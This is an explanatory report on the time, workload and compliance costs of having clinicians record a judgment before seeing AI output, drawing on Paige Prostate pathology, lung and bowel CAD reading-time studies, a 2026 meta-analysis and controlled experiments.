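# The time, workload and compliance costs of asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer

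## What a human-first workflow asks of people and where its costs arise

In a human-first workflow, a person records a judgment on a case before seeing the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, and may then revise it. The usual alternative is concurrent display, where the output is visible from the moment the person opens the case. In an AI-first workflow, the AI produces an answer or a draft, which the person then checks, edits or approves. Researchers also call human-first workflows "two-step" or "second-reader", and concurrent display "one-step" or "concurrent-reader". Most direct evidence on timing comes from medical imaging and laboratory experiments.

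A human-first workflow asks people to record an answer, called the initial judgment, before they see the AI's output. This has three costs. It takes time. It adds to workload, meaning the mental effort and fatigue of the job, which can rise even when the work takes no longer. People also don't always comply, so a service can take on the extra time and effort without getting independent judgments.

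### One biopsy slide in three orders

Paige Prostate, a program from Paige.AI, sorts scanned slides of prostate biopsies into "suspicious for cancer" and "not suspicious". On each suspicious slide, it also marks the single point where cancer is most likely. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in September 2021 for use after the pathologist's own review. The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Paige Prostate*, available in full on Innolitics' *Paige Prostate* page, lists the operating steps.

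The software processes each slide in the background as soon as the scanner produces the image, so the AI's answer exists before anyone opens the case. The pathologist opens the slide, examines all of it and chooses "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer". "Defer" means the diagnosis must wait for extra stains, deeper cuts of the tissue or a colleague's opinion. The pathologist activates the AI's output only after making this choice. If the choice was "cancer", the pathologist has nothing more to do. If it was "no cancer" or "defer" and the output marks a spot on the slide, the pathologist is prompted to re-examine the slide starting from that spot, and may change the diagnosis.

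Workflows differ in how firmly they fix the initial judgment. The operating steps require pathologists to decide before activating the tool. In the reader study behind the authorisation, 16 pathologists read each of 527 slides unaided and then immediately with the AI's output, entering their classifications in an electronic form. In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026) report a stricter requirement from three English hospitals where they introduced the same tool. In the human-first phase, pathologists had to lock a report in the study database before looking at the AI's output.

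The last phase of that evaluation used concurrent display, meaning pathologists could consult the output at any time from the start. A pathologist working this way examines the slide once, with the mark available, and makes one entry. The service keeps no record of what the pathologist would have concluded alone.

Paige summarises a Yale Medicine study of AI-first handling in a company case study. The software went through 1,876 biopsy slides, and pathologists looked by hand only at the 31.4% it had classed as suspicious or as unlike its training material. The saving is much larger than the other two arrangements allow, because no pathologist examines the remaining slides. Regulators have been slower to accept this kind of use. In radiology, Gleeson, Revel and colleagues (2023) noted in *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* that no system was yet licensed for clinical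 work in which the radiologist only checks the AI's results. Paige Prostate's American labelling also still placed the output after the pathologist's initial diagnostic review in September 2026, according to Tempus' *AI-enabled Digital Pathology* page.

### Why ask for the person's answer first

The case for the rule rests on anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees or gives pulls their final answer towards it. A pathologist who opens a slide already labelled "not suspicious" may search it less thoroughly. Anchoring on the AI's answer can lead to overreliance, which means accepting wrong output, as when the pathologist signs off a slide as benign after the software missed a tumour. Underreliance means rejecting correct output, as when the pathologist dismisses a correctly marked area as harmless tissue.

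People using Paige Prostate can make both mistakes. When the company tested the software without a pathologist, the software classed 9 of 311 cancer slides as benign, marked the wrong place on another 8, and flagged 25 of 417 benign slides.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether it matters when people see the AI's answer. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start (the concurrent group), and eight had to answer before seeing it (the human-first group). When the AI flagged a finding, the concurrent group marked it as present 71% of the time and the human-first group 65%. On the findings where experts disagree least, the concurrent group was slightly more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and slightly less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%).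 These differences are small and the experiment was too small to settle them, but their direction is consistent with anchoring.

The radiologists in the human-first group tended to stick to their own first answers. After seeing the AI's output, they changed 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI. Yet the AI alone was 94% accurate, while the group's final answers were 90% accurate. Since the two still differed on 11% of findings, the AI must have been right in roughly two of every three remaining disagreements. That ratio is uncertain because accuracy was judged against a majority vote of experts, on images chosen partly because experts disagreed about them. Even so, it suggests that requiring a first answer can reduce overreliance on the AI while increasing underreliance. Anyone using this workflow should want to know which of the two errors does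 more harm.

### Where the time goes

Reading time runs from opening a case to the final decision on it, including any review of AI output. It breaks down differently in the two orders:

Human-first time = examine unaided + record + review AI output + revise

Concurrent time = examine with AI output in view + record

If recording takes equally long in both, the price of the rule is

Added time = (examine unaided − examine with AI output in view) + review AI output + revise

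The term in brackets is how much time the AI's output saves during the examination. Human-first work loses that saving because people finish the examination before they see the output. The term can also be negative, because output shown during the examination gives people something more to check. Invented figures, in seconds per case with 10 seconds for recording, show how much the result can vary.

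| Situation | Examine unaided | Review output | Revise (average) | Human-first total | Examine with output in view | Concurrent total | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output halves the examination; careful review afterwards | 120 | 30 | 5 | 165 | 60 | 70 | +95 |
| Output slightly lengthens the examination; brief review afterwards | 120 | 12 | 3 | 145 | 135 | 145 | 0 |
| Person weighs every AI score during the examination; a glance afterwards | 120 | 5 | 0 | 135 | 150 | 160 | −25 |

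Radiology studies disagree on whether concurrent reading saves time. Gleeson and colleagues cite several in which it was faster, but the two groups in the veterinary experiment averaged nearly the same time per image, at 189 and 191 seconds.

Fogliato and colleagues expected the required first answer to slow people down substantially, but they did not detect a difference. They offer two explanations. Individuals varied so much, from about one minute per image to over six, that a sample of 19 could hide a real difference, and the concurrent group may have considered the AI's output more carefully. People who have already committed to an answer can skim the output for disagreements and move on, which is quick but wastes some of what the AI has to offer. A small time difference can therefore mean either that answering first adds little work or that people barely look at the output once they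 have answered.

Reviewing the AI's output takes the most time when the output is wrong. Paige Prostate raised false alarms on 25 of 417 benign slides, or 6%, and the FDA notes that a patient often has 12 to 14 biopsies. If false alarms struck slides independently, a man with twelve benign slides would have about an even chance of at least one. Under the human-first steps, each false alarm sends the pathologist back to a slide already judged benign. Gleeson and colleagues describe the same burden with computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious places on a medical image for a human reader. They write that CAD as a second reader is a "time-thief" for experienced radiologists, who are slowed by sorting out false marks and dwelling on lesions of doubtful importance.

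Pathologists revise few cases after seeing the AI's answer. In the Paige Prostate reader study, the average pathologist changed the classification of about 40 of 527 slides, or 8%, in a set that the company had enriched with difficult cancers. The more time-consuming part is settling disagreements, most of which end with no change. Browning and colleagues required pathologists to adjudicate defined discrepancies with the AI using either a special stain or a colleague's opinion, both of which take far longer than a second look. At the two hospitals that completed the human-first phase, this rule applied to 142 of 386 cases, or 37%. The final report differed from the locked one in 21 cases, or one for nearly every seven compulsory adjudications, and in 5 of those the change could have affected the patient's treatment.

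The third hospital completed only 11 cases this way. Browning and colleagues attributed this to the time needed for detailed data entry and compulsory adjudication, and the hospital switched to concurrent display. Pathologists form an initial judgment whenever they work without AI, so the delay came from these added tasks rather than from judging first. A service that kept the same order but sent fewer cases to adjudication would need less time, though it would also catch fewer errors if some of the 21 changes depended on adjudication.

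### What the clock leaves out

A human-first workflow may add mental effort even when it doesn't add reading time. Fogliato and colleagues argue, from psychological research on interruption and task switching, that reopening a finished analysis takes extra effort. In their study, radiologists in the concurrent group reported more strongly than those in the human-first group that the AI made them faster, although the two groups took about equally long. Staff who feel slowed down by a rule are likely to object to it, whether or not it actually slows them.

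Compliance is harder to see, because a workflow may not check for it. Paige Prostate's operating steps rely on the pathologist having fully reviewed the slide before activating the output, but they describe no check that this has happened. Someone in a hurry can make a perfunctory entry, an initial judgment given only to unlock the AI's output, with little or no examination of the case. Such an entry appears in the timing data as a short unaided examination, which makes the human-first order seem to add little time.

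Even conscientious people may judge differently when they know that the AI's answer is coming. Browning and colleagues describe a pathologist who noticed a tiny focus, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering a stain to confirm this. The pathologist recorded the case as benign for the time being, expecting the AI to flag the focus and support the request for a stain. The AI did flag it, and the final diagnosis was a low-grade cancer. The pathologist would have ordered the stain if no AI had been available, but on paper the AI had caught a tumour that the pathologist missed.

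Judging before seeing the AI's answer can also make people work harder. At one hospital, pathologists gave an inconclusive "atypical" diagnosis in 9.2% of cases in the human-first phase, compared with 6.0% before the AI arrived and 3.9% under concurrent display. Browning and colleagues suggest chance as one explanation. Another is that pathologists looked harder, and overthought some cases, because they did not want to look worse than the AI. If so, the rule made them more careful but also less certain, and comparing reading times alone would not have revealed the added doubt.

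### What "AI saves time" usually compares

Claims that AI saves time are common in this field, but most don't address the effect of asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer. Paige advertises that its software cuts the time to read and report each slide by 21.94%, based on a study in which four pathologists diagnosed 105 biopsies first unaided and later with the software. Because the study compared work with and without AI, it cannot show how the saving would change if pathologists had to give their own diagnosis before seeing the output.

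The headline result from the English hospitals, a 30.1-hour fall in average turnaround at one of them, has the same limit because it compares concurrent display with the period before the hospital had the AI. The other two hospitals showed no statistically significant change. Turnaround also differs from reading time because it runs from the laboratory's receipt of the case to the signed report, including waits for stains and second opinions. All three hospitals ordered special stains for fewer cases under concurrent display, which may account for part of the reduction.

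The FDA expected "some limited" time savings from Paige Prostate, although the software's reader study measured accuracy. In the authorised workflow, the pathologist finishes a full examination before seeing the software's result, so the software cannot shorten the unaided read. Any saving would have to come afterwards, for instance from fewer stains or consultations.

To isolate the burden of judging first, a study has to give comparable people the same AI and the same cases, and change only when the AI's output appears. Browning and colleagues used both orders in two hospitals, but they designed the human-first phase to measure changes in diagnosis and did not measure turnaround time in that phase. The veterinary experiment made this comparison with 19 people.

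## Reading times in medical imaging

Since at least 2007, researchers have compared how long readers take when they judge a scan before seeing the results of computer-aided detection (CAD) and when they see those results from the start. They have mostly used computed tomography (CT) scans of the lungs and bowel. Human-first reading was slower in all six CAD comparisons below that timed both, whereas the two orders took about equally long in the veterinary X-ray experiment. How much slower it was depends a good deal on how the researchers measured reading time.

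### Timing the two orders fairly

In a fair timing study, the same people read the same cases in both orders, human-first and AI-first, with weeks between sessions, and the researchers randomly assign which order each person uses first. They also need a rule for handling idle time and must state what they are comparing the human-first time with.

It matters that the same radiologists read in both orders, because reading times vary about as much between radiologists as between the two orders. Hsu and colleagues (2021) timed three junior and three senior readers in *Performance and reading time of lung nodule identification on multidetector CT*. According to the breakdown in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026), the juniors took 183 seconds per scan without CAD and the seniors took 128, a difference of 55 seconds.

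Giovanni Foti of the University of Verona presented a study with this weakness at the 2010 European Congress of Radiology. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, two board-certified radiologists did the unaided and human-first readings, while two residents did the concurrent ones. If the residents were slower, as Hsu's juniors were, the concurrent times came out too long and the study understated how much time the human-first order adds.

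Reading times vary even more between scans than between readers. Unaided reading averaged 135 seconds per scan in Foti's study and 582 seconds in *Computer-aided detection (CAD) of lung nodules in CT scans* (Roos, Paik and colleagues, 2009), where a typical scan contained more than nine nodules. If a study used harder scans for one reading order, the difference in reading time between the orders would come mostly from the scans.

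A radiologist who remembers a scan finds its nodules faster the next time, so when a study uses the same cases twice, whichever reading order is tested later looks quicker than it is. Studies usually address this by leaving a gap between sessions. Taylor, Charman and colleagues (2008), in *CT colonography*, left six weeks, and Beyer, Zierott and colleagues (2007), in *Comparison of sensitivity and reading time for the use of computer-aided detection*, left a median of 14 weeks.

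Waiting doesn't remove the effect of practice, though. People speed up as they learn the task and the software, which is why Taylor and colleagues also randomised the order. Beyer's four radiologists all used concurrent display first and read human-first later, so whatever they had learned shortened their human-first times. In *Comparison of two reader modes of computer-aided diagnosis in lung nodules* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the eight readers also did their human-first readings last, after reading the same 40 scans twice. Human-first reading was still slower in both studies, so practice can't explain the result, and the true difference may be larger than the measured one.

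Recorded reading times also include interruptions, such as phone calls. Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, had to account for this because they used hospital records and counted the time between one signed report and the next as reading time. They included only weekend sessions, when radiologists came in solely to read screening mammograms. They also excluded each radiologist's first report of the day, because the time since the previous report would have included the night before.

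They then excluded unusually long readings. They converted each radiologist's times to logarithms, so that a few very long readings would not dominate, and estimated the standard deviation by dividing the spread of the middle half of the values by 1.349. Extreme values barely affect this estimate. They removed every reading more than 2.5 of these standard deviations above the radiologist's own median. In an invented example, a radiologist with a median of 120 seconds, and with the middle half of readings between 80 and 180 seconds, would have a cut-off of about nine minutes.

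This rule removed 111 of 1,945 mammograms, or 6%. Some of them may have taken a long time because they were hard to read, not because a phone call interrupted the reader. A strict cut-off can therefore understate the added time if people spend longest on the AI's output in hard cases.

Without a rule for handling unusually long readings, the mean reading time can mislead. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026) reports that the mean fell from 28.0 seconds without AI to 9.5 seconds with it, while the median fell from 6.0 to 3.0. A department planning on the mean would expect to save 18.5 seconds per case, about six times the drop in the median. The long readings that raised the mean might have been difficult scans or interruptions, but it's impossible to tell which from the mean and median alone.

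The last requirement, a stated comparator, is the easiest for readers of a study to check. Beyer's radiologists took 337 seconds per scan in the human-first order, 294 unaided and 274 with concurrent display. The human-first order therefore added 43 seconds compared with unaided reading, or 63 compared with concurrent display. The first figure is relevant to a hospital buying its first AI system, and the second to a hospital that already owns the system and is deciding when to show its output.

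Hu and colleagues point out that Beyer's team and two others took their unaided times from the first part of the human-first session and ran no separate session without AI. A radiologist who knows that marks are coming may hurry through the scan or take more care than usual, so this first part is not quite the same as working without AI. The problem does not affect the comparison between the two orders, because that uses only total times.

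### Lung scans

Most direct comparisons concern lung nodules, small round spots on a chest CT that can be early cancers. Radiologists look for them by scrolling through a stack of thin image slices.

Beyer's 63-second gap is the smallest in the group. In *Computer-aided detection of lung nodules on multidetector CT* (Matsumoto, Ohno and colleagues, 2013), three experienced radiologists and three residents read 50 scans both ways. They averaged 132 seconds with concurrent display and 210 in the human-first order, a difference of 78 seconds. Hsu's six readers, who read 150 scans, took 124 and 197 seconds, a difference of 73. Hu's eight readers, who ranged from interns to experienced radiologists, took 165 and 294 seconds on low-dose scans of cancer patients, a difference of 129.

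Three of the studies timed unaided reading as well, so it is possible to separate the time spent reviewing the marks afterwards from the saving lost during the examination:

- In Beyer's study, review of the marks took 43 seconds and the lost saving was 20.
- In Hsu's, review took 41 seconds and the lost saving was 32.
- In Hu's, review took 59 seconds and the lost saving was 70.

Review time is fairly similar across the three studies, which is surprising given that their software spans some fifteen years. The lost saving varies much more, and in Hu's study it accounts for over half the gap. That study used a deep-learning system, which learns to recognise nodules from many example scans. If newer software mainly speeds up concurrent reading, the human-first order becomes slower by comparison, even when checking the marks takes no longer than before. Three studies are too few to establish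 such a trend, and Hu's readers were also looking for unusually small nodules, 90% of them under 4 mm.

Foti's figures are the outlier. Human-first readings took 330 seconds, against 195 with concurrent display and 135 unaided. Concurrent reading took a minute longer than unaided reading, so the CAD marks saved no time during the examination. But this comparison was also between residents and specialists, so the extra minute can't be attributed to CAD alone.

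### Bowel scans and mammograms

CT colonography produces images of the bowel, which radiologists search for polyps. This takes longer than reading a lung scan because the bowel is long and winding and radiologists use both flat slices and three-dimensional views. In Taylor's study, ten radiologists read 25 of these examinations in both orders. Concurrent display took 2.9 minutes less than human-first reading, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) of 1.9 to 3.8 minutes. This study has the best design of all the timing comparisons because it used a randomised order, a fixed gap and the same readers throughout.

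In a larger trial, 16 experienced radiologists read colonographies unaided, human-first and with concurrent display, again in randomised order and at least a month apart. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2015) reused the trial's data in *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, which gives reading times of 7.9 minutes unaided and 8.7 minutes with concurrent display, but none for the human-first order.

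Those two times still limit how much time the human-first order could have added, because concurrent display saved these radiologists no time and instead slowed them by 0.8 minutes. If their unaided examination had stayed at 7.9 minutes and reviewing the marks afterwards had taken less than about 50 seconds, the human-first order would have been quicker than concurrent display. Taylor's result suggests that such a short review is unlikely, but differences in software and radiologists could explain some of the difference between the two studies.

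*Interpretation time of computer-aided detection at screening mammography* (Tchou et al., 2010) reports on five radiologists who read 267 screening mammograms in ordinary clinical work. An observer timed each radiologist's reading without CAD, then the extra time they took to consider the CAD results. This extra step lengthened the reading by 19%. The study did not test concurrent display, so the mammogram evidence shows how much time CAD adds after an unaided reading, but not whether showing the CAD results from the start would be faster.

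Schwartz and colleagues qualify that figure by noting that the observer's presence may have made the radiologists self-conscious and that the timing added a step to their work. They also compare it with an earlier study by Khoo's team, in which reading a film mammogram took 25 seconds without CAD and 45 seconds with it. Reviewing the CAD output took nearly the same time in both studies. Those roughly 20 seconds were an 80% increase for Khoo's fast readers but only about a fifth for Tchou's slower ones, so the percentage increase at one clinic is a poor guide to the increase at another.

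The table gives times per case. Sensitivity is the share of real nodules or polyps that readers found, except in Boone's data, where it is the share of patients with polyps whom readers identified.

| Study | Task | Readers and cases | Unaided | Human-first | Concurrent | Human-first minus concurrent | Detection: unaided / human-first / concurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues, 2007 | Lung nodules | 4 readers, 50 scans | 294 s | 337 s | 274 s | +63 s | 68% / 75% / 68% (nodules over 4 mm) |
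| Foti's study, from AuntMinnie and Singh and colleagues, 2010 | Lung nodules | 4 readers, 100 scans | 135 s | 330 s | 195 s | +135 s, between different readers | 74% / 86% / no figure |
| Matsumoto and colleagues, 2013 | Lung nodules | 6 readers, 50 scans | no figure | 210 s | 132 s | +78 s | Score out of 1: no figure / 0.72 / 0.70 |
| Hsu and colleagues, 2021 | Lung nodules | 6 readers, 150 scans | 156 s | 197 s | 124 s | +73 s | 64% / 82% / 80% |
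| Hu and colleagues, 2022 | Lung nodules | 8 readers, 40 scans | 235 s | 294 s | 165 s | +129 s | 44% / 67% / 65% |
| Taylor and colleagues, 2008 | Bowel polyps | 10 readers, 25 scans | no figure | no figure | no figure | +2.9 min | Odds against unaided, polyps of 6 mm or more: 1.0 / 1.5 / 1.3 |
| Boone and colleagues, 2015 | Bowel polyps | 16 readers, 102 scans | 7.9 min | no figure | 8.7 min | unknown | 57.5% / 64.4% / 62.1% |
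| Tchou and colleagues, 2010 | Mammograms | 5 readers, 267 cases | no figure | 19% above unaided | not tested | unknown | no figure |

The right-hand column helps show whether the extra time improves results. Human-first reading and concurrent display both usually beat unaided reading. Two of the lung studies found a clear difference between them. Beyer's radiologists caught 75% of nodules over 4 mm when they read human-first and 68% with concurrent display, which was no better than without CAD. Foti also reported significantly higher sensitivity for human-first reading, but specialists did those readings and residents did the concurrent ones. Matsumoto, Hsu and Hu each found a gap of about two points that could be due to chance.

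These small gaps, Taylor's odds and Boone's percentages all favour the human-first order, so it may bring a real but modest gain. But Taylor's results are more mixed than the table suggests, because concurrent display scored slightly higher (0.88 against 0.86) on a broader measure that also counts false alarms.

### The 2026 meta-analysis

The most recent attempt to combine these times is a meta-analysis that Singh and colleagues published in October 2026. It uses weighted averages across studies to compare each order with unaided reading. Human-first use added 77.5 seconds per case across three studies (95% confidence interval −57.5 to 212.6). Concurrent use changed the time by −11.4 seconds across two studies (−498.7 to 476.0).

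Taken at face value, these intervals are too wide to show whether either method saves or adds time. Human-first reading might save a minute or add three and a half. Concurrent reading might save or add about eight minutes, although people read these scans unaided in less than three.

Much of this width comes from the number of studies. A confidence interval extends on each side of the average by

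margin = multiplier × standard error

where the standard error measures how precisely the studies pin down their average. Working back from the published intervals, it was about 31 seconds for human-first use and 38 for concurrent use, so the two were not far apart. With a large number of studies the multiplier is 1.96. With three studies it rises to 4.30 and with two to 12.71, because two or three results give very little idea of how much such studies vary. Hence margins of 135 seconds (4.30 × 31.4) and 487 seconds (12.71 × 38.4).

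Whether the increase in reading time for the human-first order is statistically significant depends on the multiplier used to calculate the confidence interval. With 1.96, the interval would have run from about 16 to 139 seconds, and the increase would have been significant. The larger multiplier is the right one for three studies, but the non-significant result reflects how few studies were pooled and is no reason to think that reviewing CAD marks takes no time.

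The averages mix unlike results, so more data of the same kind would not fix them. Foti's human-first readings took 195 seconds longer than unaided ones, and Hsu's took 41 seconds longer. With concurrent use, Foti's readers were a minute slower than unaided readers, while Hsu's were 32 seconds faster. The average of −11.4 seconds matches neither result, and Foti's one-minute difference comes from comparing residents with specialists.

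Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that reading time was not among the outcomes in their registered plan. They had to estimate the spread of the reading times in Foti's study from the longest and shortest readings, and they could not account for the same radiologists having read the same scans in each condition. They warn that this probably makes even these wide intervals too narrow.

Singh and colleagues also reran the calculation, leaving out one study at a time. The human-first figure rose to 95.9 seconds without a study by Bogoni's team and fell to 62.4 seconds without Hsu's. In their results, they conclude that the figure is not robust, but in their limitations section they call it significant and robust, which contradicts both that conclusion and their own interval.

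The check on concurrent use had a different error. Singh and colleagues report that leaving out either of the two studies changed the estimate to 0.00 seconds. Leaving out one study should give the other's result, and neither result was zero. The figure looks like a placeholder from software that could not run the calculation.

The pooled time for human-first reading is 89 seconds longer than the pooled time for concurrent reading, but the two averages come from different sets of studies, since Bogoni's team contributed a human-first time and no concurrent one. The difference also carries the uncertainty of both averages and Foti's mismatch of readers. It falls within the range of the individual lung studies, which are better evidence because each compares radiologists with themselves. The meta-analysis of seven studies omits Beyer's, Matsumoto's and Hu's, which are three of the four lung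 comparisons that used the same readers in both orders.

Singh and colleagues left Roos's study, which had a 582-second baseline, out of the human-first average. In that study, three radiologists read 20 scans with a mean of 9.5 nodules per scan, compared with two to four in the other studies. Singh and colleagues argue that including it would have biased the result and made the pool much more varied.

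However, a long baseline doesn't by itself make the added time long, because the outcome is the difference between two readings of the same scan. Variety isn't a good reason for exclusion either, because the statistical model used is designed to handle studies that differ. Leaving Roos out made the pooled studies more alike, but it limited the 77.5-second average to scans with few nodules. It remains unknown how far, or in which direction, including Roos would have moved the average. A clinic that follows up patients with widespread cancer reads scans more like Roos's 20 than like those in the average.

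### What makes the added time longer or shorter

The number of CAD marks is the best-documented influence on reading time. When Schwartz and colleagues fitted one model to all ten radiologists and 1,832 mammograms, each additional mark lengthened the reading by 4.35% (confidence interval 2.80% to 5.92%). They had suspected from their own experience that radiologists ignore the marks when there are a lot of them. Their initial analysis seemed to support this, but it had tested each radiologist separately, with too little data on each to detect an effect.

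The percentages compound, so a reading that takes 120 seconds with no marks would take about 125 with one mark and 131 with two, the median number. At 17 marks, the most on any mammogram in the study, the time would double, although the estimate is uncertain at high counts because few mammograms had that many marks. Tchou's team had also found that review took longer with more marks.

Complicated breasts may both attract marks and take longer to read, which would exaggerate the marks' effect on reading time. Schwartz and colleagues adjusted for the number of images, breast density and the radiologist's conclusion, but accept that they can't be certain the extra time was spent on the marks.

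False marks take up time because a radiologist has to look at each one before dismissing it. Foti's software produced an average of four per scan. His two specialists evidently rejected most of them, since their own false findings fell slightly when they used CAD, but the timing shows no saving from this accuracy. Other readers accept more of the marks. Hu's readers reported 2.7 false nodules per scan unaided and 4.1 with CAD, in either reading order. Studies that count only the false findings in the final report leave out the marks that readers examined and rejected.

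Larger image sets take longer to read in every order. In Schwartz's model, each extra image added 8.71% to the reading time, so a mammogram with six images instead of the standard four takes about 18% longer. Consistent with this, the gap between the two orders was nearly three minutes on colonography, compared with one to two minutes on lung scans. Returning to a mark is probably slower when the radiologist has to find the spot again in a long set of slices and a three-dimensional view, though no study has isolated this effect.

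Some of the added time may have been spent waiting for the software. Singh and colleagues note that Foti's software took an average of 45 seconds to outline the lungs. If his radiologists started it after their own reading, and the wait counted towards their reading time, this would explain nearly a quarter of the 195 seconds that human-first reading added. Software that analyses each scan before anyone opens it avoids this wait.

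Experience has a less consistent effect. In Boone's data, concurrent display cut reading time from 11.2 to 8.9 minutes for ten radiologists new to colonography, but lengthened it for experienced readers. On these figures, a human-first rule would deprive novices, but not experienced readers, of a large time saving. But the novices had all done their unaided readings first, so they had already practised on over 100 cases when they read with concurrent display two months later. On lung scans, Hsu and Hu found that concurrent display was the quicker order for both junior and senior readers.

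Boone and colleagues suggest that the novices were faster because they paid less attention to stretches of bowel that the software had left unmarked, which is a form of overreliance. In that case, part of the extra time that human-first reading takes is spent examining places that people would otherwise have skipped. Beyer's results fit this explanation. His radiologists were 20 seconds faster with concurrent display than unaided and found no more of the larger nodules, so the marks had replaced some of their searching.

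### Evidence on current systems

Most of these times come from older CAD systems. Singh and colleagues searched without date limits, but the newest study in their timing averages is Hsu's, from 2021. Hu's 2022 study used a deep-learning product on scans from 2017. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have timed both reading orders with a current system.

Recent timing studies mostly compare reading with AI to reading without it, and even on this comparison their results conflict. With AI, both readers in *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (2025) slowed down by about 15 seconds, while those in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) sped up by 43 seconds.

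Extrapolating from the older figures is risky because better software can both reduce and increase the added time. Fewer false marks would shorten the review that follows a human-first reading. More trustworthy marks would also let people with concurrent display work faster, which would widen the gap between the two methods. Based on the lung studies' figures, the gap could shrink to well under a minute or grow to more than two minutes with a new system, and a service would have to time its own staff using both methods to find out.

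## Decision times in controlled experiments

Experiments outside computer-aided detection differ on whether people take longer when they answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. Veterinary radiologists took about the same time in either order, while people solving timed logic puzzles took at least a third longer when they had to answer first. Deadlines explain much of the difference, because they change how carefully people check AI output that is already on the screen.

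### Radiologists without a deadline

Fogliato and colleagues set no time limit in their 2022 experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists. The radiologists marked each possible finding on an X-ray as present or absent, estimated its likelihood on a slider and could say that they wanted a colleague's opinion. The concurrent-display group saw the AI's confidence next to every finding, and a red triangle wherever it reached 60%. The human-first group saw neither until they had answered and clicked a button.

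The software timed each image. Fogliato and colleagues discarded the roughly 3% of readings that lasted over 15 minutes, assuming that the radiologist had taken a break. Some of these may have been real work, since the radiologists said that complex cases take them 10 to 20 minutes in their normal jobs, but the choice of cut-off did not change the findings.

The two groups' average times per image were only two seconds apart. The medians were 152 seconds with concurrent display and 139 seconds human-first, assuming that Fogliato and colleagues list them in the same order as their other results, which their wording leaves slightly unclear. Either way, the differences are tiny beside the uncertainty. The standard errors of the two averages were 22 and 36 seconds, which gives the difference between them a rough 95% margin of

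1.96 × √(22² + 36²) ≈ 83 seconds

The true difference could be zero, or more than a minute in either direction. That range includes the gaps of 63, 73 and 78 seconds in three of the lung-scan studies, so the veterinary result doesn't contradict them. Fogliato and colleagues planned their sample to detect differences in agreement with the AI, not in speed.

Requests for second opinions give some support to their suggestion that the concurrent group weighed the AI's output more carefully. When radiologists marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, the concurrent group asked for a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, against 6% in the human-first group. For findings that need immediate care, the figures were 22% and 9%. When the radiologist and the AI both reported a finding, the concurrent group asked less often than the human-first group, at 1% against 3%. The concurrent group apparently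 became less sure when the AI disagreed and more sure when it agreed. These rates are imprecise because radiologists asked for second opinions on only about 1% of all findings, and some never asked.

The human-first group often spent little time on the AI's output after revealing it, which fits with how rarely they revised their answers.

The human-first group still rated the AI's help with speed at 2.5 out of 7 on average, against 4.2 in the concurrent group. Fogliato and colleagues take this to mean that the human-first group felt more slowed down by the AI. The low rating may also have been an accurate report that the AI didn't save them time. The question was about the speed gained by using the AI, so the natural comparison is with working without it, and output that appears after the examination can't shorten it. Nobody in the human-first group had tried concurrent display, so they couldn't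 say whether it would have been quicker.

Dissatisfaction grew during the experiment. Across all 40 images, the concurrent group found the AI useful on 36% and the human-first group on 17%. The gap was under 10 percentage points on the first five images and about 30 on the last five, so a short pilot could miss most of the resistance to a human-first rule.

The setting also differed from a clinic. The radiologists had one image per dog and no medical history, used unfamiliar software, and knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers.

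### Logic puzzles with and without a timer

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) varied the deadline in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. They recruited members of the public online to prescribe medicine to sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules. Some rules led from symptoms to a medicine, and others to an intermediate symptom needed for a further rule. In one puzzle, for example, brain fog implied low blood pressure, and low blood pressure together with migraine, thirst and bloating called for tranquillisers.

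The best medicine earned one point, and one that fitted the rules but used fewer of the symptoms earned half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.70. It also named an intermediate symptom that led to its recommendation, so participants could check its reasoning.

Participants worked without AI, with concurrent display, in the human-first order, or with a mixture of these. Under time pressure, they saw one clock for the whole session and another that allowed 60 seconds for each puzzle. The puzzle clock turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, then ran into negative numbers, but participants could keep working. In the human-first order, the puzzle clock was set to a further 20 seconds after the initial judgment.

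In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute shifts, with the timers on in alternate shifts. In the second, 316 people worked for one 20-minute block, and each person had the timers on either throughout or not at all. Overreliance in the table is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that participants gave as their final answer.

| Experiment | Timers | No AI | Concurrent | Human-first | Added time | Accuracy: concurrent / human-first | Overreliance: concurrent / human-first |
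|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | 63 s | 48 s | 65 s | +17 s | 0.74 / 0.75 | 51% / 37% |
| 1 | On | 41 s | 39 s | 56 s | +17 s | 0.72 / 0.75 | 56% / 42% |
| 2 | Off | 86 s | 76 s | 79 s | +3 s | 0.77 / 0.79 | 41% / 36% |
| 2 | On | 44 s | 41 s | 55 s | +14 s | 0.74 / 0.76 | 59% / 44% |

In the first experiment, the human-first order took significantly longer both with and without timers. Overreliance was 14 points lower in both settings, although Swaroop and colleagues do not report that difference as statistically significant. In the second experiment, the orders took about the same time without timers. With timers, the human-first order took significantly longer and produced significantly less overreliance.

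The untimed results differ because time pressure carried over into the untimed shifts of the first experiment. Participants who started without a timer sped up after working a timed shift, and they stayed fast after the timer was removed. Practice alone doesn't explain this, because people in the second experiment practised for the same 20 minutes, yet those who never saw a timer took 76 seconds per puzzle with concurrent display, compared with 48 seconds in the untimed shifts of the first experiment. The second experiment is therefore the better guide to unhurried work, and it agrees with the veterinary result.

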